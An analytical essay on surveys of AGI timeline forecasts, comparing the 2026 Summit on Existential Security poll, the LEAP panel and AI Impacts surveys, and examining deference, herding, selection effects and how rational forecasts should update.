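People who won't explain a timeline in public may still give a date in an anonymous poll. In February 2026, 59 people answered one before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on catastrophic risks. The organisers asked by what year AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than a person. It was enough that somebody could build such AI, even if nobody used it.

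The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The earliest was 2027 and the latest 2045. In 2020, Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2050, later than all of these answers.

Even among these respondents, only 22% (13 people) thought AGI was at least as likely as not by 2030, while 73% thought so by 2035. An optional question asked for the year by which they gave AGI a 25% chance, and the median of the 48 answers was 2030. Several respondents said they gave later dates because the question included manual jobs. One would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone, because robots seemed likely to take longest.

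Respondents could give similar medians and still be very uncertain. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, far wider than the gap between the earliest and latest medians at the summit. The organisers asked for the 25% and 50% points but no later ones, so the survey doesn't show how much probability the 59 respondents gave to much later dates.

### Other groups and other milestones

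Wider groups of experts have given later dates, though they were answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in 2025. The panel began with over 300 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute published the panel's AGI dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, conducts the surveys of published AI researchers.

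| Who answered | What has to exist | Combined or median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | AI that could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025, including manual ones, better and more cheaply than people | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | AI on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Most LEAP panelists must agree that it exists | If this happens before 2100: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 |
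| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | The same | If this happens before 2100: 50% by 2047 |
| Published AI researchers, October 2023 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Published AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines that could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |

The LEAP dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. Multiplying the figures gives a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it combines medians from two separate questions.

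Commenters on the EA Forum disagreed about why the summit's dates were so much earlier and closer together than those of AI Impacts' respondents. One attributed the difference to the definition, since the summit had replaced "all" with a more practical 90%. The definition surely matters; *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, calls "every task" a very high bar because it includes physical as well as intellectual tasks. Another commenter thought the main reason was that the surveys had reached different people.

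The LEAP results support the second explanation. LEAP's milestone excludes physical work, which summit attendees expected to take longest, and allows AI to cost more than a human worker. Yet LEAP's experts expected their milestone 17 years later than summit attendees expected theirs. LEAP's milestone is stricter in requiring AI to master every mainly non-physical occupation, but this seems unlikely to explain the 17-year difference.

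People who work closer to the technology also don't consistently expect faster progress. In LEAP's first three rounds, the institute made 408 comparisons among its computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Profession therefore probably doesn't explain the difference between the summit's attendees and LEAP's experts.

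LEAP's use of a vote may also push its dates later. The forecasts can't be scored until someone decides whether AGI has arrived, so the institute asks when most panelists will agree that it has. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045.

In an earlier LEAP question, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. As titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario will answer 30%, whether she is 51% or 99% sure of that share. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings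 stood. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability of a majority, though it is still partly a forecast about the panel.

LEAP's experts have underestimated near-term AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that their median forecast for a hard programming test was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey, a group closer to the safety community, forecast benchmark results more accurately, and Epoch AI reports that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. This suggests that LEAP's AGI dates may be too late, but the evidence is weak because short-run accuracy had little relation to long-run views in the 2022 forecasting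 tournament.

### The same survey, decades apart

In the AI Impacts surveys, the wording of a question affects the answers about as much as the choice of respondents. AI Impacts asked some respondents about a milestone defined by tasks, which it calls high-level machine intelligence, and others about one defined by occupations, which it calls full automation of labour. It also asked half the respondents for the year by which their milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the medians of the raw answers from October 2023.

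| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a given time |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years (2043) | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years (2063) |
| Every occupation | 70 years (2093) | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years (2073) |

Someone who expects even odds of arrival within 20 years should answer 50% when asked for the chance of arrival by then. Researchers who were asked for the chance gave a median answer of 30% at 20 years, and reached 50% only at 40 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks adds another half-century to the date in the first column. So most respondents can't have had a firm date in mind when they answered.

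Predicted dates seem to be unusually sensitive to a question's wording. Other answers varied less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of a question about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth.

AI Impacts got its published dates of 2047 and 2116 by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski instead pooled the two milestones and took the median, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had very little confidence that the median was better than the average, but was more confident that reports should show how much the experts disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of their probabilities ranged from 1% to 60%.

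He also found evidence that people had reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date. AI Impacts had encouraged this a year earlier by giving only the task date in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), where it acknowledged that it was "biasedly" leaving out the question that had produced much later answers in 2016. A newcomer who hears that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 will think their views are much closer to the safety community's than if she had heard 2116.

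The same post shows how the passage of time can be mistaken for a change of mind. It described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the researchers now expected to wait 37 years instead of 45. But six years had passed since then, so the forecast date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. AI Impacts later revised the 2059 figure to 2060.

These surveys are better at showing change than at giving a date. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were nearly identical in each round, so any bias in the wording should affect every round similarly. Between 2022 and 2023, the task date moved 13 years earlier and the occupation date 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Since both moved in the same direction, the shift was probably real, at least among the people who replied.

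The people who respond to these surveys may not be typical. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader pointed out that only 15% of the researchers had responded, and that those who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares how different groups of researchers responded, but this can't directly show whether people less interested in the subject stayed away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the related worry that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Either bias could make the forecast dates too early.

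Survey results can also be out of date when they are published. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". Todd judged their forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics to be far too late. Their answers are still useful for studying how beliefs spread, because they predate both METR's chart and *AI 2027*, so neither can have influenced them. The summit's respondents had had almost a year to absorb both.

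### The echo-chamber objection

The summit's organisers described its attendees as "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety and existential risk. One commenter on the EA Forum objected that organisers invite people partly because they agree with a certain cluster of ideas, tell them to read memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, then poll them and announce that leaders agree. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking in the field.

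His main example was the summit's support for spending more on preventing people from using AI to seize power, but the objection applies to dates too. An organiser agreed that the group was heavily selected, since the event was about existential risk, but thought the reading had mattered less than the commenter implied. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted memos proved less popular than others. Many people had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, though the organiser lacked complete data on this.

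This is a fairly good answer about the memos, but it doesn't address the complaint about the invitations. Another commenter explained why invitations matter for timelines in particular. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety, so few of them become leaders in it. People who worry about the harms of existing AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The organisers had given a similar warning about their risk estimates.

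The survey partly tests this. If short timelines make people worried, attendees who gave earlier dates should also have given higher chances of catastrophe. They tended to, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), with differences in dates accounting for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. However, people who expected a long wait and weren't worried had probably stayed out of the field, and their absence would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

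A broader guest list might not have changed the median much. Judging by the AI Impacts surveys, more academic machine-learning researchers would probably have made the dates later, but more people from Anthropic would probably have made them earlier. A third commenter listed five groups with their own views, including these two, MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development. One attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. This commenter cared less about numbers than about whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus.

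### From a result to a reason

A newcomer may hear only that AI safety leaders expect AGI in 2033. She may reasonably give this some weight, but she will give it too much if she imagines 59 separate investigations. Many of the respondents know each other and have read the same forecasts. If everybody's errors are correlated to the same degree, statisticians can work out how many independent opinions would be as informative as the average of the group:

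equivalent independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With 59 people, the average is worth about nine independent opinions if the correlation is 0.1, and about three if it is 0.3. Nobody knows the correlation, but even a modest one removes most of the benefit of asking so many people.

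The newcomer may then answer a survey herself. Suppose the summit's group stays at 2033 and the rest of the field would say 2041 on its own judgement. If the others close a quarter of the remaining gap to the published figure each year, they will say 2039 after one year and about 2036 after three. A survey of the whole field would show timelines getting shorter, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. People who took this trend as fresh evidence would shorten their timelines again.

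Published results can also correct a false impression. The summit survey found that 78% of its respondents gave AGI less than even odds of arriving by 2030. That should have lengthened the timeline of anyone who had gathered from social media that everyone in AI safety expected AGI by then, and who was deferring to that supposed consensus. It is not known which effect is larger. In 2022, researchers asked people whom they deferred to, but the answers don't show how much a published median changes readers' forecasts.

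### No one has followed the same people

The summit survey shows what one influential group believed in February 2026, but not how they came to believe it or what they had believed before. The few earlier polls are little help in answering those questions. In October 2022, 42 people, most of them readers of Astral Codex Ten, answered a survey on AI risk, and 37 agreed to have their answers published. Their median date for an AI catastrophe was 2054, or 2045 among those who considered themselves at least marginally expert. The 12-year difference between 2045 and the summit's 2033 isn't a reliable measure of changing beliefs, because the questions were about different events and there is no sign that the same people answered both.

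Recruitment makes such comparisons less reliable, because the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. If the original 400 staff kept an average forecast of 2045 and 700 newcomers arrived with an average of 2033, the field's average would have fallen to 2037 without anyone changing their mind. Two surveys of different people aren't enough to tell this apart from a change of opinion across the field.

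Following the same people avoids that problem, and LEAP has done this for another question. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters estimated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all participants, 15% raised their estimates by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point, which the averages alone would not have shown. But the Forecasting Research Institute did not ask the panel the AGI question in 2025, so its data can't show how the members' timelines changed.

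A similar panel of safety researchers would distinguish changes of mind from recruitment, but not evidence from imitation, because either can lead a person to give an earlier date. The organisers could ask everyone for two dates, an independent impression and an overall view. They could also show last year's median to a random half of the respondents before anyone answers. If those who saw it gave dates closer to that median than the others did, the difference would measure how much the survey itself was changing people's stated beliefs.

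## Deference, selection and the charge of herding

If survey respondents took their dates from the same few forecasters, their answers add little to what those forecasters have already said. Sam Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that this was true of the whole community. According to Clarke, it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines, but few had done the work to form an independent impression, and people rarely explained how they had arrived at a date. People might be treating each other's dates as separate judgements when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

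Clarke worried that this would make people overconfident, because they would keep hearing the same view and think the question was mostly settled. Friends who talked mostly to each other might also come to favour the same date for no good reason, although he saw some benefit in different groups planning for different dates. He asked people to say where their views came from. For example, someone might say that she had spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, or that she trusted Cotra, who seemed to have thought about it most.

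A commenter under the post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI would soon pass a certain threshold. They believed it because smart people they trusted had told them so. The commenter asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The predictions were therefore probably much closer to one independent forecast than to a dozen. Hassabis was right, and AI passed the threshold about a year later.

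### Whom people named

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a survey that Clarke ran at Kokotajlo's suggestion. They said whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines.

Respondents gave two answers, Cotra and their own independent impressions, at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each with at least roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below these four. Clarke also scored the answers by rank, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order a little but left the overall picture the same.

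He then grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions. Cotra, Christiano, Karnofsky and the biological anchors model formed an Open Philanthropy cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI formed a second, and Kokotajlo was alone in a third. The clusters still overlap, because Kokotajlo had used Cotra's model and her 2022 revision drew partly on discussions with him. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Kokotajlo may therefore have been relying on the same model each time.

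Clarke listed several limits. Anyone could respond, so the 91 respondents probably don't represent forum users in general, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on timelines. A ranking of three names doesn't show how much weight each one carries. And nobody had defined how long someone must examine an argument before the conclusion counts as their own.

That vagueness matters because so many respondents named themselves. Commenters suspected that some had done so because having a view of one's own sounds better. One respondent publicly wondered about this and said that, looking back, what they had called an inside view was mostly confusion, objections to other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five or seven years had "trickled down" to them, even though they would have given those forecasts less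 weight if they had been seeing them for the first time. Another commenter suspected that people who named less famous forecasters were indirectly deferring to the famous ones.

The answers fit Clarke's guess fairly well but do not prove it. Five people dominated the list, and some respondents who claimed independence probably got their views from those five.

### What ten correlated opinions are worth

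The formula used above to discount the summit survey comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). If ten people's errors have a correlation, r, of 0.8, their opinions are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent opinions. The table gives the equivalent number for other groups.

| Number of people | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
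|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.25 |
| However many | No limit | 3.3 | 1.25 |

If ten forecasters are each typically wrong by ten years and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts would typically be wrong by about three years. If their errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the average would still typically be wrong by about nine.

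By the same arithmetic, a group gains more from consulting an outsider than from adding another member of the same circle. An eleventh member raises the group's value from 1.220 independent opinions to 1.222, which fits the remark by Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, that an additional correlated expert adds "usually very little". An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's raises it to 2.2, provided that her opinion gets nearly half the weight. A commenter under Clarke's post thought people in AI safety often dismissed sceptics such as Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus instead, and might even expect AGI sooner because Marcus had said that deep learning couldn't produce it. They would reply that Marcus is less accurate than they are, whereas the calculation assumes equal accuracy.

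Shared sources also inflate confidence. Another commenter cited a rule from the academic literature that someone who learns another person's probability should multiply her odds by theirs. Under this rule, a woman who gives AGI by 2035 an 80% chance (odds of 4:1) should move to 94% (16:1) when she learns that a friend agrees. Four such friends would take her past 99.9%. This is reasonable if all five reached 80% from separate evidence. If they all got it from the same blog post, she should still say 80%.

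A correlation of 0.8 is high, but experts in other fields have reached it. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected figures from earlier research:

| Who made the judgements | Correlation between them |
|---|---|
| 13 managers and sales staff at Time magazine, predicting how many pages it would sell | 0.60 |
| Medical experts | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| Economic forecasters | 0.82 to 0.96 |
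| Sports forecasters | 0.84 to 0.97 |

Some of these figures may exaggerate the problem. The formula needs the correlation between errors, but two people's forecasts can be correlated simply because both are tracking the same real changes. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied expert forecasts whose true answers later became known, and found only modest dependence in how close the experts' middle estimates came to the truth.

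Nobody can measure how correlated forecasters' errors about AGI dates are, because that would require many questions of this kind with known answers. The nearest evidence comes from benchmark forecasts, where Steinhardt's contestants, the Samotsvety team and Lifland all greatly underestimated progress on the MATH test.

### Copying, selection and pressure

Even a perfect measurement of the correlation wouldn't show what caused it. Herding in the strict sense means copying others, but a community's stated views can also converge because people with longer timelines stay away, or because members don't say what they think.

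Copying is hard to notice when a forecast comes with reasons. A person who hears technical reasons for thinking AI is ten years away may feel that the reasons persuaded her, when she was mostly trusting the speaker. One of Clarke's commenters thought this happened nearly always, at least to some degree. The reasons she hears are also selective, since a speaker who believes a forecast seldom volunteers the best arguments against it.

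An exchange over an 80,000 Hours article on software engineering shows how views shared in conversation can end up published as fact. The draft stated, without a source, that many experts "now" thought existing methods might lead to transformative AI. A reviewer pointed out that "now" implied a growing number and asked for evidence. A senior figure at Anthropic replied that the number was growing and that they didn't want to lose the point to "measurability bias". The sentence stayed in. The writer later explained that it was also based on surveys and conversations with many others in the field, and the reviewer had agreed that it was probably true. But readers of the article couldn't have known this, and might have counted the sentence as new evidence of what experts think.

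Selection, which commenters had raised as an objection to the summit survey, can also reinforce itself. One EA Forum writer described how people join because they expect AGI soon, then become senior, choose the research topics and award the grants, and how newcomers adopt the outlook those topics assume. By their own account in Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers also joined the field because of Yudkowsky's writings, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction. People drawn in by the same author are likely to share some assumptions before they look at any forecast.

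Social pressure changes the dates people give without changing what they privately believe, and it can push those dates earlier or later. Kokotajlo thought that people with short timelines kept quiet because the wider public regarded short timelines as crazier than long ones. A sceptical forecaster thought that leaders in the San Francisco Bay Area treated arguments for short timelines as the rational ones, which gave people there a strong social reason to find them convincing. Both could be right, since a researcher may sound more alarmed at a party in Berkeley than when talking to a journalist.

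These explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Copying | People move soon after someone they trust moves, with no new evidence in between, and move back if that person does |
| Selection | Members hardly change their own dates, but newcomers arrive with earlier dates than the people who leave or never join |
| Pressure | People give one date under their own names and another in anonymous polls |
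| Shared evidence | People who don't know each other move in the same direction, soon after the same result |

The evidence is patchy. Lifland says he shortened his median partly because of the people around him, which fits copying, though he may also have heard better arguments from them. Respondents to the anonymous summit survey gave later dates than social media posts would suggest, which fits pressure towards short timelines, or perhaps only shows that people with alarming views post more. The most useful people to ask about selection would be those who looked into AI safety and decided not to pursue it, but no survey described here has followed them. Timing can help separate copying from shared evidence, because a change of view that came before a result cannot have been a response to it.

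One of Clarke's commenters proposed a more direct test of copying. An experimenter would ask people how likely some claim about AI is, show them a probability given by an expert in the field, an academic from another field or a layperson, and then ask again. Comparing the second answers with the multiplication rule would show whether people move too far towards the probability they were shown, and whether that depends on who gave it.

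### Arguments nobody stayed to make

The most developed criticism of selection came from a member of Samotsvety in an early 2023 EA Forum post. The member argued that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AGI would be a catastrophe, and that no comparable community had put the same effort into finding arguments against. The post was more about the danger from AI than about when AGI would arrive, but the reasoning applies to both.

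In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who look into short timelines, one in ten finds them convincing, and half of those stay to work on the subject, which makes 50 advocates. Of the 900 who aren't convinced, one in a hundred cares enough to spend years on a rebuttal, which makes nine critics. A newcomer who reads everything both sides have written will find more than five advocates for every critic, even though nine out of ten people who considered the question weren't convinced.

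The imbalance affects the quality of the arguments as well as their number. A neuroscientist who thinks AGI is far off will probably raise an objection that advocates answered years ago, and she will seem to lose the argument. If she had spent several years on the question, she might have found a much better objection. The forecaster's teammates compared this with Christian theology, which has far more full-time defenders than full-time opponents. A fair-minded outsider will hear sophisticated replies to every common objection, whether or not the doctrine is true.

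Some advocates had remarked that each new person had their own reason for doubt, so persuading them took an individual conversation. The forecaster saw this as a warning sign. If a hundred sceptics each bring one objection to an advocate who knows all the standard replies, the advocate can win every conversation without anyone weighing the objections together. The forecaster was also uneasy that moving to the Bay Area so often raised people's estimates of the risk, because taking people away from their usual friends makes them more receptive to many beliefs, including false ones.

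This is a good reason to discount a feeling that one side has all the arguments, but it can't show which side is right. The same teammates acknowledged that defenders of evolution, who are correct, have equally one-sided collections of replies to creationists. They suggested checking whether people move towards a view or away from it as they learn more. The forecaster also warned that the post was partly a reaction to a version of the worldview that perhaps nobody still held. The post's own estimate was only about a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be feasible and affordable by 2070. That looks low after nearly four more years of rapid progress, so people can overcorrect for biased arguments.

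Another critic, writing on LessWrong, argued that many believers in short timelines recite arguments that someone once had good reason to make. In the critic's view, these people adopted the timeline first and picked up the arguments afterwards, rather than arriving at them by trying to work out when AGI will come. The critic claimed to be able to recognise such people in conversation because they have no worked examples that hold up under questioning, no open questions of their own and no sensible idea of what would change their minds.

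Someone with short timelines objected that it is normal to change one's mind in response to other people's arguments. Most of this person's views had developed from other people's ideas, but they had thought about those ideas and checked whether they seemed true. A third participant added that people hold most beliefs on "vibes" unless they can easily verify them, and that this usually works well enough. The critic agreed in general but considered timelines a special case, since they are unusually uncertain, attract hype, and beliefs about them determine where a great deal of money goes. More than five funders had turned down the critic's preferred cause, enhancing human intelligence, saying that timelines were short.

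The conversation test is useful, but it measures how well people understand a belief, not where they got it. A student can discuss evolution well and still have first believed it because her teacher did. There is no sign that the critic applied the test equally to people with long timelines, many of whom must also be repeating someone else's view.

### Agreement without copying

Experts can agree closely without ever having met. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available clues and adds some random mistakes. If two experts give every clue equal weight, the correlation between their opinions is

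r = 1 / (1 + d)

where d is the variance of their random mistakes divided by the variance of the conclusions that an error-free expert would reach across many cases. If d is 0.25, the correlation is 0.8, the same as in the example of the ten forecasters. Using different clues doesn't make experts independent either, because the clues themselves tend to be correlated. Someone who watches benchmark scores and someone who watches AI companies' revenue have both seen a steep rise.

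This answers the charge of copying, but it doesn't make the agreement stronger evidence. Ten readers of METR's chart share its errors, so their opinions together are little better as evidence than one. That one opinion may still be very good. The formula measures only how much nine more people add to the first, not how strong the first person's evidence was.

Deferring to somebody can also be the sensible choice. In *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026), a LessWrong user described being tempted to defer to Kokotajlo or Cotra. Both had spent thousands more hours on the question and had better information, so the user saw little chance of improving on either of them. The user half-jokingly considered assigning a different forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result.

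The user gave this up after realising that "There exists no neutral deferring". Choosing superforecasters favours people with a record of accuracy in other subjects, and choosing the heads of AI companies favours people with inside information. Either choice already requires a judgement about what matters, so the user decided to learn enough about the arguments to choose well. Deriving a date from scratch was never a serious alternative, because it would have meant ignoring every existing forecast and learning machine learning first.

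A debate about superforecasters shows how hard that judgement is. One LessWrong commenter would defer to people who have a good record in exactly the right subject, work in a field that weeds out those who are wrong (as mathematics does), regularly make arguments that prove correct when checked, or are honest and much cleverer than oneself. The commenter thought that superforecasters met none of these four conditions on AI. Another replied that this was partly circular, because a person who judges experts by whether their arguments seem right will end up trusting the experts who already agree with them. Track records avoid this problem, but they mostly cover short-run questions.

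Relying on very few people isn't necessarily a mistake. Researchers who used simulations and 90 existing data sets found that averaging the judgments of about five knowledgeable people gave accurate results in a wide range of settings. Clarke's respondents had, in effect, picked five people, but several of those people had influenced one another. It is also hard to tell who is knowledgeable about an event that has never happened.

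Clarke complained more about silence than about deference, and others have suggested similar remedies. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) recommends saying when one might be deferring, and respecting how much effort it takes to investigate everything for oneself. The commenter who was sceptical of superforecasters wanted people to state their independent impressions in public, even if these are less accurate on average, because listeners learn more from them. If everybody states a blend of everyone else's views, later listeners can't tell what each person thinks independently.

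### Deference towards later dates

Kokotajlo argued that herding had made timelines too long, whereas people who make the charge usually assume it made them too short. Cotra's published median was still 2050 or later at the time. Someone had objected that his calling 20 years or more a "long" timeline made a radical position sound like the consensus and might set off a cascade of people copying each other. Kokotajlo agreed that such cascades were a big problem, but he thought they were one of the main reasons timelines were as long as they were.

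He had two pieces of evidence, both of which he called weak. The first was a poll under an earlier post, which asked readers for their inside views (their independent impressions) and their overall views after taking other people into account. The inside views pointed to notably shorter timelines, which suggests that deference was making those readers' overall estimates later. The second was the secrecy described earlier. People who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet or were evasive about their reasons.

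The poll is the better evidence because it compares two answers from the same person, which avoids selection between groups. But the respondents were readers of Kokotajlo who chose to answer, and he may have influenced their inside views. A gap between the two answers shows which way deference shifted these respondents' views, but not which answer was closer to the truth.

The direction in which deference pulls forecasts also depends on whom people defer to, and that has changed. Suppose a reader's independent impression is 2035 and she gives equal weight to the most prominent forecast she knows. In 2021 that was probably Cotra's 2050, so she would have said 2042 or 2043. If she used the summit median of 2033 in early 2026, she would say 2034. Her stated date would move more than eight years earlier even though her own reading of the evidence had not changed.

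Deference can push a forecast both later and earlier at once. In 2026 an EA Forum commenter, who gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, reported that taking other people's views into account made the median somewhat later. It also raised the probability of very early dates, because some of those people expected AGI even sooner than the commenter did. The commenter usually gave numbers closer to their own independent view to avoid setting off a cascade, but admitted that after so many conversations it was hard to say what that view was.

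## Whether timelines moved before or after the evidence

If forecasters were responding to evidence, they should have revised their timelines soon after surprising results, sometimes earlier and sometimes later, and should be able to say which result changed their minds and why. If they were herding, they should have revised their timelines after prominent people announced new dates, even without a new result, and should seldom have moved back.

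Private information complicates the test. An employee of an AI company may revise her timeline in response to a new model months before the public sees it, and the revision will look as if it came before the evidence. Prominent forecasters also tend to comment within days of an important result, so it can be hard to tell whether their followers responded to the result or to the comment.

### How a sound forecast should change

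A forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as AGI arriving by the end of 2030, should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is:

probability today = expected value of probability tomorrow

Suppose a researcher gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 40% chance, and a company is about to publish a test result. She sees a 25% chance of a strong result, which would raise her estimate to 70%, and a 75% chance of a weak one, which would lower it to 30%. The weighted average of those two estimates is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, which matches her current estimate. If the average were 50%, she would already have reason to raise her estimate to 50%.

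A long run of forecast revisions in the same direction is suspicious. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, eight in a row in one direction would happen less than 1% of the time. Someone who has raised her probability eight times in a row was probably either responding too little each time or following other people whose estimates kept rising.

A series of upward revisions can be rational if the downward revisions that didn't happen would have been larger. Suppose a researcher is sure that AGI will arrive in five years unless progress stalls, and she thinks there is a 20% chance of a stall each year. She starts at 33%. Each year without a stall raises her probability, to 41%, 51%, 64%, 80% and then 100%. All five revisions are rational because each year there was also a chance that her estimate would fall to zero.

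The rule also limits how far a forecaster should expect to move. If she starts at probability p, the chance that she will ever reach a higher probability q is at most p/q. In 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and a forecaster who follows the rule could have up to a 43% chance of making such a move. At most one in 18 forecasters who start at 5% should ever reach 90%, unless many of them are surprised by the same thing.

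A forecaster can expect her median to move later without making a mistake. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 6.7% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have waited. Her median is then always ten years away, so she can be 93% sure that next year it will be a year later. Her probability of AGI by a fixed date falls slightly each year that AGI doesn't arrive, but the small chance that it does arrive, which would raise that probability to 100%, balances the fall.

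A predicted date that keeps getting later is often, but not always, a sign of bad forecasting. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a sceptic recalled that in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk had promised fully self-driving cars within about a year. If each promise had had even a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been about one in a thousand.

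Medians can also make a modest change in probability look dramatic. Between 2018 and early 2020, Kokotajlo raised his probability of human-level AI by 2040 from 30% to 40%, according to old forecasts collected by the AI Futures Project. The group roughly converts this to a shift in his median from 2070 to 2050.

### From GPT-3 to the reasoning models

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. By November, Kokotajlo gave about even odds that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. The AI Futures Project counts this as an AGI median, twenty years earlier than the one he held at the start of the year. His forecast moved at most six months after the announcement. Between those dates he had also put his own numbers into Cotra's draft model, so he could cite that calculation as well as GPT-3. He can't have been adopting the community's view, since its best-known forecast was still 2050.

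Lifland's median forecast in 2021 was 2060, about the same as Karnofsky's. He discounted what people in AI safety said because he thought the field attracted people who expected AGI soon. This was a sensible precaution against herding, but it made him slow to respond to GPT-3.

In April 2022, a LessWrong post urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm about short timelines. The writer, who later retracted the post, was responding to several results from the previous few days, including Google's language model PaLM. One critic strongly rejected the idea that AGI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and considered Karnofsky's median of about 2060 the most reasonable consensus. The critic gave technical reasons, such as the shortage of data in many fields, but also relied on other people's opinions, arguing that nobody they had met outside effective altruism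 seriously believed AI could take over within decades.

Another participant predicted that a new survey of AI researchers would give a median well before 2060, because language models had improved faster than people expected. The comment got many upvotes. The survey came out that summer, and the researchers' median date had barely changed. One person who had upvoted the comment later said it had been mostly wrong. Forecasters in the community had assumed that the evidence was changing outsiders' timelines as much as their own.

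At least one of the forecasters changed his timeline soon after the MATH result at the end of June 2022. Within a month, in July, Lifland moved his median from 2060 to 2050, citing the result and writing that he and the other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress", as expected if timelines moved in response to evidence.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Kokotajlo's median had fallen to 2027 by December 2022, and the AI Futures Project links the drop to his joining OpenAI. The company already had GPT-4 by then, so a revision that looks premature to an outsider may have been a response to evidence. But he had also just started working with people who were trying to build AGI, and nobody can now separate the effect of GPT-4 on his forecast from that of working at OpenAI.

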